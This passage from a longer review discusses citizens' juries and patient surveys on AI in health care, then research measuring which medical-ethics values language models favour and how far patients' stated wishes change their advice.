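The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit recruiter, invited 6,000 randomly chosen households. It received replies from 109 eligible people and selected a group that resembled the population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Thirty people took part, 28 of them to the end, and each received A$1,015. They spent 15 days online, where four experts explained how AI and screening work and what benefits and harms to expect. They then met in Sydney for three days. The share who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11%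 to 86%.

A recommendation needed the support of 24 jurors. Fifteen passed, 13 of them unanimously. Among other things, the jury wanted:

- a national charter for AI in health care, with an independent body to manage it
- access to AI for all Australians, and the choice to refuse it
- training for health workers before they use a system
- compulsory reporting of bad outcomes and misuse
- approval only for systems that perform at least as well as current practice.

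One juror opposed making diverse training data compulsory, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better. Carter and colleagues note that this juror shared the others' aim of fairness and disagreed only about how to achieve it.

The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* reports that the jury led to a 12-person consumer panel and an invitation for Stacy Carter, who led the project, to join a New South Wales taskforce and help put the recommendations into practice. The university also reports, in *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?*, that the recommendations informed a national policy roadmap.

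The federal government has done less. The Australian Department of Health's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a review of health law, lists the jury's report in its references. In the department's own consultation, over 70% of those who answered the question also wanted a body dedicated to AI in health care. The review's seven findings mention a need for national leadership but propose neither the charter nor the independent body, and the department concluded that its existing laws could largely accommodate AI. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an editorial about the jury, Sullivan and Pointon (2024) had warned that its real value would depend on timely and systematic implementation.

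### Ireland and Britain

A jury of 24 people met in Ireland from September to December 2024. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), IPPOSI, which brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, organised the jury and published its 25 recommendations in February 2025. Silicon Republic's *Citizens’ jury wants an AI healthcare regulator in Ireland* reports that the jurors asked for a regulator with legal powers, an independent commissioner to protect patients' rights, and the option of diagnosis or treatment without AI "where feasible".

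In Britain, 78 people attended workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026. They ranked accuracy above everything else and generally expected AI to be at least as good as the relevant clinician, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings prepared for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its report in September 2026. The commission can only advise the medicines regulator, which decides what to do.

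The Irish and Australian juries both asked for independent oversight and a way to refuse AI. But Ireland, Britain and Australia are rich, mostly English-speaking countries, so agreement among them is poor evidence of what people want elsewhere.

### Heart patients in three countries

*Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* (Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of patients in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom on the decision to implant a defibrillator, a device that can stop a deadly heart rhythm with an electric shock. The operation carries risks, and some patients fear the shocks or later regret having the device. The researchers averaged the answers to related questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

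| View | Germany | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is useful and should support medical decisions | 4.08 | 3.79 | 3.76 |
| Patients should know whether and how algorithms are used | 4.50 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Patients want to take part in the decision | 4.58 | 4.32 | 4.50 |
| Algorithms should make or determine the decision | 2.63 | 2.84 | 2.56 |

Lindinger and colleagues call the pattern broadly similar across countries. Where countries differed significantly, nationality accounted for less than 5% of the variation in answers, and the rest was among patients from the same country.

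The name given to the technology affected support more than the country did. Support for leaving the decision to "personalised risk prediction" averaged 3.13, compared with 2.18 for "AI", although real systems often combine the two. That gap is about three times the largest national difference in the table. A researcher who used one term in Germany and the other in Britain could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in national values.

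These results are weak evidence against large national differences. The 441 patients from the three countries chose to take part, many after hearing of the survey through patient groups, and they were unusually well educated. Such patients may resemble each other across borders more than the general populations do. The three countries are also close neighbours. A survey that included places where doctors often tell the family about a serious illness before telling the patient might find more disagreement about who should see an algorithm's result.

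The survey had no question about how high the risk of sudden death should be before a patient gets a defibrillator. Patients in two countries could agree that AI should advise and doctors should decide, but still want different thresholds.

The patients' wish for transparency is compatible with the English jurors' choice of accuracy over explanations in medicine. The survey didn't ask patients to give up anything for transparency, while the jurors would have had to accept more errors to get an explanation. Telling patients that a doctor used AI doesn't make the program less accurate, so a health service could do that and still choose the most accurate system.

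### Small groups and their organisers

A jury is too small to measure public opinion precisely. Even if the 36 English jurors had been a random sample, their 20 votes for the middle system in recruitment would be consistent with public support of anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The two juries also followed the same programme but disagreed on this case. Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. The medical votes are more convincing because they were lopsided and similar in both cities.

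Jurors are also volunteers. In Australia, fewer than 2% of invited households produced an eligible applicant, and Carter and colleagues accept that these volunteers may have been more civic-minded than most people. They reply that the political purpose of the selection is to give everyone an equal chance of an invitation and to bring together a diverse group. They add that in larger groups individuals may contribute less and blocs can form. This is a good defence of juries as a source of considered reasons, but it doesn't justify treating jury votes as estimates of public opinion.

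Organisers can influence the result through their choice of question, witnesses and examples. All four experts who addressed the Australian jury were co-authors of the study, and Carter led the discussions. Frost and colleagues, most of whom had helped to run the jury, later checked it against criteria from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They found evidence that it met 67 of 77 requirements. However, the organisers had not told jurors who chose the evidence, published the names of their expert advisers or declared those advisers' interests. Nearly a third of jurors felt they had too little time, and three thought that not everyone had an equal chance to speak.

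Frost and colleagues answer that no jury can be ideal, and that it is more useful to ask how close a jury comes. Their reply is more credible because they published their own mistakes. The English project had a stronger safeguard because the researchers who analysed the jurors' reasons had not designed or run the juries.

The advice is also not binding, and for good reason, since thirty unelected people should not decide how a whole country receives health care. But officials can promise in advance to respond publicly, so that they would at least have to explain why they rejected a recommendation. Australia's college of radiologists made such a promise to the jury. Frost and colleagues say officials responsible for the relevant policies should have been more involved.

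### From a recommendation to a threshold

The Australian jury required AI to perform at least as well as current practice, and the British workshops produced a similar rule. This works for a program that finds more disease without causing more false alarms, but it doesn't settle what to do with one that is better in one respect and worse in the other.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have a disease. Doctors find 80 of them and cause 495 false alarms, while a program finds 85 and causes 693. The program causes about 40 extra false alarms for each extra case it finds. Someone who thinks a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the program, while someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad would prefer the doctors. To follow the jury's recommendation, a regulator would still have to choose between these views.

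Designers of health AI often stop at general values too. In *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh (2025) reviewed nine studies and found that six identified people's values but only two dealt with prototypes. The public can help with more specific choices. In one of the nine studies, people with dementia, their relatives and care staff in Denmark helped design a tracking app and had to resolve conflicts between values such as safety and privacy.

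Juries could also come closer to choosing a number if organisers asked narrower questions. The English jurors chose easily between specific systems, and Frost and colleagues suggest that a narrower question might have helped the Australian jury with its shortage of time. A health service could show jurors how many cases the AI would miss at each of three thresholds, how many healthy people it would send for tests and how long everyone would wait, and then let them choose.

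That choice might become outdated if the disease became rarer or the maker updated the software. Residents of Tondo, for example, could instead say how many false alarms they would accept from tuberculosis tests for each extra case found. That kind of answer would last longer, because staff could use it to work out a new threshold as long as each kind of mistake did the same harm as before.

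## Language models that give medical advice

Unlike X-ray software, a language model that gives medical advice has no alarm threshold that a health service can raise or lower. It answers questions on almost any subject in ordinary sentences. Its value judgements come from its training and the instructions it receives.

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90% of boys his age. He has no known disease, and his growth hormone peaks at 8 in a standard test. The usual cut-off is 10, but many countries outside the United States use 7, so his result could count as deficient in one country and normal in another. Two years of daily injections might make him 2 cm taller or do nothing.

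The researchers gave this case to OpenAI's GPT-4 and told it to take the view of the boy's doctor, his insurer or his parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) reports that the model recommended treatment when answering as the doctor and gave scientific reasons for refusing to pay when answering as the insurer. Seeing both answers might help a doctor, but a family that reads only the insurer's answer can't tell that someone instructed the model to take that side.

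A model without such instructions still has a default, which depends partly on who trained it. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with help from only about 40 contractors.

### Fifty dilemmas for models and doctors

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, present VALUEPRISM, a test of which values a model favours by default. Each of its 50 cases offers two courses of action that a reasonable doctor could recommend. The cases set four standard values of medical ethics against each other:

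- **Autonomy** means respecting the patient's wishes.
- **Beneficence** means doing what is best for the patient.
- **Nonmaleficence** means avoiding harm.
- **Justice** means sharing benefits and burdens fairly.

In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator after severe bleeding in the brain. She may survive with serious disabilities. Her parents want treatment to continue, but some staff think it is causing her too much suffering. The doctor must either continue intensive care or take her off the ventilator and keep her comfortable, and both options are legal.

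GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because medical evidence alone could settle them. In January 2026 the researchers gave each of the remaining 50 cases to 12 models, ten times per model. Twenty-five American physicians also answered every case once.

In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the physicians' votes. But a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its answers varied no more in the cases that split the physicians than in the others. The models usually mentioned values on both sides before repeating the same recommendation.

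Consistency is not a fault in itself, since patients don't want random medical advice. But patients who all ask the same model get advice based on the same priorities, whereas different doctors have different priorities. For the same reason, a patient can't get a second opinion by asking the model again.

### Inferring weights from choices

To find out what lies behind the choices, the researchers gave each option a mark for each value: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's mark from the first's gives a difference D for each value. A statistical method called logistic regression then finds the four weights w that best fit a decision-maker's choices:

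log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + w₄D₄.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. They are 0 when p is 0.5.

In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. If releasing the patient does the exact opposite, the two options differ by +2 or −2 on each principle. The weights in the table follow from the published results. Justice is set at 0 because only the gaps between weights matter in this case.

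| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (hold minus release) | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Physicians' weights | 0.320 | 0.209 | 0.036 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2's weights | −0.221 | 0.409 | −0.042 | 0 |

For the physicians, the sum is −0.640 + 0.418 + 0.072 = −0.15, which corresponds to a 46% chance of holding the patient. For GPT-5.2, it is 0.442 + 0.818 − 0.084 = 1.18, or a 76% chance. GPT-5.2 nearly always repeats its answer to a given case, so the 76% is best read as the share of cases with this pattern of values in which it would choose to hold the patient.

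The last step turns the weights into a value profile, four shares that add up to 100%. The researchers divide each weight by 0.262, raise e to the power of the result, and divide that by the total for all four values. They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known profiles of 500 simulated decision-makers. Dividing by a number below 1 also magnifies the differences between weights. The physicians' weight of 0.320 for autonomy becomes a share of 43.7%, and a weight of 0 becomes 12.9%. The 43.7% share therefore does not mean that physicians followed the patient's wishes in 43.7% of cases.

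### Less weight on autonomy

The table gives the physicians' pooled profile and those of seven of the 12 models.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
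| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The last four models were further from the pooled profile than 95% of individual physicians were, and they gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8% of the weight. The 25 physicians gave it 16.7% to 81.3%. All 12 models were below the pooled figure for autonomy, and six gave it less weight than any physician did.

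The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on how the options were marked. When eight physicians marked the options again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the marks, mostly because they differed over whether an option affected a value at all. With the new marks, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. But Gemini and Mistral's model were still closest to the physicians, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still furthest away. The evidence that GPT-5.2 differs from these physicians is therefore stronger than the evidence that it puts beneficence first.

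The physicians were also a narrow group. They all worked in the United States, were recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and volunteered about an hour each. A panel from a country where doctors defer less to patients might be closer to GPT-5.2. OpenAI paid for part of the research, but there is little sign that this helped the company, whose model was the furthest from the physicians.

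Profiles also go out of date. In July 2026 the researchers tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its share for autonomy was 12.0%, about twice GPT-5.2's, and its share for justice was less than half GPT-5.2's. The two models' usual recommendations differed in six of the 50 cases.

### How far a patient's wishes change the advice

A model's default would matter less if the model changed its advice when patients said what they wanted. Chandak and colleagues tested this indirectly with three models. They reversed the meaning of passages about values, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment. The recommendation changed 23% of the time, compared with 3% when they asked again without changing the text.

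In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested it directly with two cases based on the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a drug or alcohol problem. Basu gave each case to each of four models 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a sentence such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

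| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift, in points | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's preference every time, so a patient could easily overestimate how much difference it made. Basu describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift. The correct range is 13% to 27%, as in the study's own index, because the largest possible shift is four points.

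It is hard to know whether these shifts are too small. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so they could move only one point towards less treatment. Sometimes a patient's preference should change nothing, for instance if someone who may be having a heart attack prefers natural remedies. Nobody checked the models' ratings against a doctor's. The study is a pilot, with two cases and one run of each trial. Its clearest finding is that models differ in their defaults and in how much they respond to patients' preferences.

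Basu also tried six ways of rewording the instructions to GPT-5.2. The two best were asking it to score each treatment against several criteria and asking it to state its default values first. Each raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four out of eight to five, which could easily be chance. Asking the model to list the patient's values before answering made it slightly less responsive.

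### Kohane's triage experiments

The Harvard physician and computer scientist Isaac Kohane wants to measure such priorities around the world. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) reports a first attempt, using triage, the decision about which patient to see first. GPT-4o wrote 1,800 short patient descriptions. Kohane drew 200 random pairs and decided who in each pair should get tomorrow's only free appointment. Three models then chose between the same patients, before and after seeing 100 of Kohane's decisions on other pairs.

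The table shows agreement with Kohane as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.17 means agreeing on just under 60% of pairs.

| Model | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs, after examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
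| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The examples increased GPT-4o's agreement with Kohane and seem to have reduced that of the other two models, though with three runs per model some of this could be chance. In another test, the patients came from three groups of clearly different severity, and Claude agreed with Kohane perfectly. When Kohane changed the standard so that anyone with eye pain came first, Claude's agreement fell to 0.31 and stayed there even after it saw examples. A clinic with an unusual local priority could have the same difficulty.

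These models are now old, and other doctors would not accept one doctor's choices as a standard. Kohane acknowledges this, and it is the reason for the larger project.

### The Human Values Project

*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes an international effort to collect medical decisions. Its main part, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record what lay people and professionals decide in many medical situations and what they think they ought to decide. Harvard Magazine reports that the project plans to test models in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States. Researchers could then see how well a model matches each community's decisions and whether tuning improves the match.

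No decisions from those places appear to be public yet. Kohane also co-wrote the growth-hormone article and the VALUEPRISM study, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of mostly American researchers.

### Other countries and languages

Most of the data from elsewhere concern related questions. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked professionals whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it. Among medical respondents, 57% in the United States favoured adapting it, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Models given the same survey and told to answer as professionals from those countries did not reproduce these differences. English prompts pushed them towards uniform answers and German prompts towards adapted ones, the reverse of the human pattern.

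Other tests show that the language of a question can change a model's answer. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) found that language affected both the reasoning and the diagnosis. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two widely used models in English and Chinese on stigma and on how severe they judged a person's depression to be. A screening service that relied on such a model could in effect have a different threshold for each language without anyone choosing it.

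A model does not necessarily adopt Chinese values when someone writes to it in Chinese. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral judgements with those of people who had answered in their own languages. The models generally matched people best when prompted in English, whatever language the people had used. If the models were adapting to each culture, they should have matched Chinese speakers best in Chinese. Much of the variation between languages therefore seems to come from models performing worse in languages other than English. Better training could reduce that variation without settling whose values the model should follow.

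Teams outside the United States have begun to study medicine. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026), by a French-led group, covers brain imaging. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers in Germany and Japan, audits how models differ in their advice on ethical cases. No study has yet put together an equivalent of the VALUEPRISM panel with doctors from several countries, so nobody can say which country's doctors a given model most resembles.

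### Labels that disclose a tool's values

One remedy is to tell buyers and users what a tool favours. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that Kohane and colleagues proposed a "Values In the Model" label in *NEJM AI* in 2026. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A tool shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, and the label would help them see why the tools differ.

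Developers would have to declare any deliberate tuning. Testers would also run the tool on a large set of cases and compare its choices with those of patients, doctors, insurers and others. In one case, a young woman with anorexia refuses food supplements. Among clinicians, 53% prioritised preventing harm, which favours a feeding tube, and 47% prioritised respecting her refusal. Fourteen language models also disagreed with each other.

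The main difficulty is keeping labels accurate. A label based on GPT-5.2 would have been wrong about some of GPT-5.6 Sol's advice. One label per model is also too few, because GPT-5.2's default rating in Basu's study was 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient. Testers must also run the tool with the hospital's or insurer's instructions in place, or the label won't reflect the kind of influence seen in the growth-hormone case. The library's test cases also need to be replaced regularly, because widely used ones end up in the data that developers use to train new models.

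A label is most useful to the hospital that buys the tool, because a patient in an emergency department can hardly read it and choose another hospital.

### Consulting several models

A hospital could instead put each question to several models with different profiles. Chandak and colleagues discuss such "juries" and point out that choosing the members and deciding how to count their votes are value judgements too. Running several models also costs more and takes longer.

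In their data, the share for autonomy averages about 16% across the 12 models, and no model reaches the physicians' 43.7%. A vote among the models would therefore probably also give autonomy less weight than physicians do, and if the models all agreed, the result could look better supported than it is.

Asking several models the same question is more useful for revealing a disagreement than for settling it. If two recommend a feeding tube and two recommend waiting, the doctor learns that the choice may depend on values and can ask the patient. This fails when the models share a bias, because they then agree and the doctor gets no warning.

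### Tuning to the patient or the community

Tuning a model to each user would change the advice itself. *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, by Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, reviews the idea of "value flexible" systems, which adapt in this way. For example, a navigation aid for people with dementia could have one setting that favours safety and another that favours freedom, so two users who disagree could each have the one they want.

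This works best when the user bears most of the consequences. It cannot settle a triage decision in which patients compete for one available appointment. It also cannot resolve a conflict between one person's own wishes. Someone with dementia may want both freedom and safety, and somebody still has to choose the setting, perhaps after the person with dementia no longer can.

Developers also cannot yet count on the tuning to work. Kohane's examples seem to have made two models worse, and Basu's best instructions helped little. Newer models may follow such guidance better, but a hospital would need to test that on cases where the patient's wishes should change the advice.

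People in the same community can hold different values. The American physicians differed widely on autonomy, and the heart patients surveyed in three European countries differed far more within each country than between countries. A model tuned to the national average would therefore suit many patients badly. Community values make more sense as a starting point for patients who have not said what they want, and a patient's stated wishes should override them.

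### When local values are unjust

Harvard Magazine reports that someone at a conference asked Kohane whether ethical codes would have to vary by postcode. Kohane answered that developers can and should tune models to reflect local differences. One objection is that some local norms are unjust. Suppose that doctors in one district usually ask a husband's permission before treating his wife. A model tuned to their decisions would recommend asking the husband in every case, with the added authority of a medical system, even after some of the doctors had changed their minds.

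Rich countries have the same problem. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting a standard estimate of kidney function according to whether the patient was Black. Researchers had added the adjustment to make the estimate more accurate, but critics argued that it delayed Black patients' access to transplants. Yu and colleagues recount how a national task force recommended a new formula that did not include race. They warn that values taken from past decisions may reflect "pernicious societal biases". Medical records also reflect payment rules and overwork, so a model trained on them can learn what a hospital usually does rather than what its staff think is right.

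Without local tuning, every district gets the developer's default, including whatever is unjust in it. A better answer is to limit what local tuning may change. In the University of Minnesota's *Use of AI in Healthcare Decisions Could Violate Patient Rights*, the lawyer Susan Wolf argues that testing medical AI against established patients' rights is crucial. If local tuning had to respect those rights, a community could decide how strongly the default advice favours a longer life over a more comfortable one, but not whether a woman's own consent counts.

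The law on patients' rights also differs between countries, and it fails to protect patients where it is unjust. International human rights, which Paulo and Kirchmair proposed as a tie-breaker for cars, would be a firmer limit. Kohane's plan to record what people think they ought to do, as well as what they do, could also help. If most women in the imagined district said the decision should be theirs, local opinion would give developers a reason not to copy the doctors. But if most women shared the doctors' view, the survey would not reveal a problem, and only a limit set from outside would protect a woman who disagreed.
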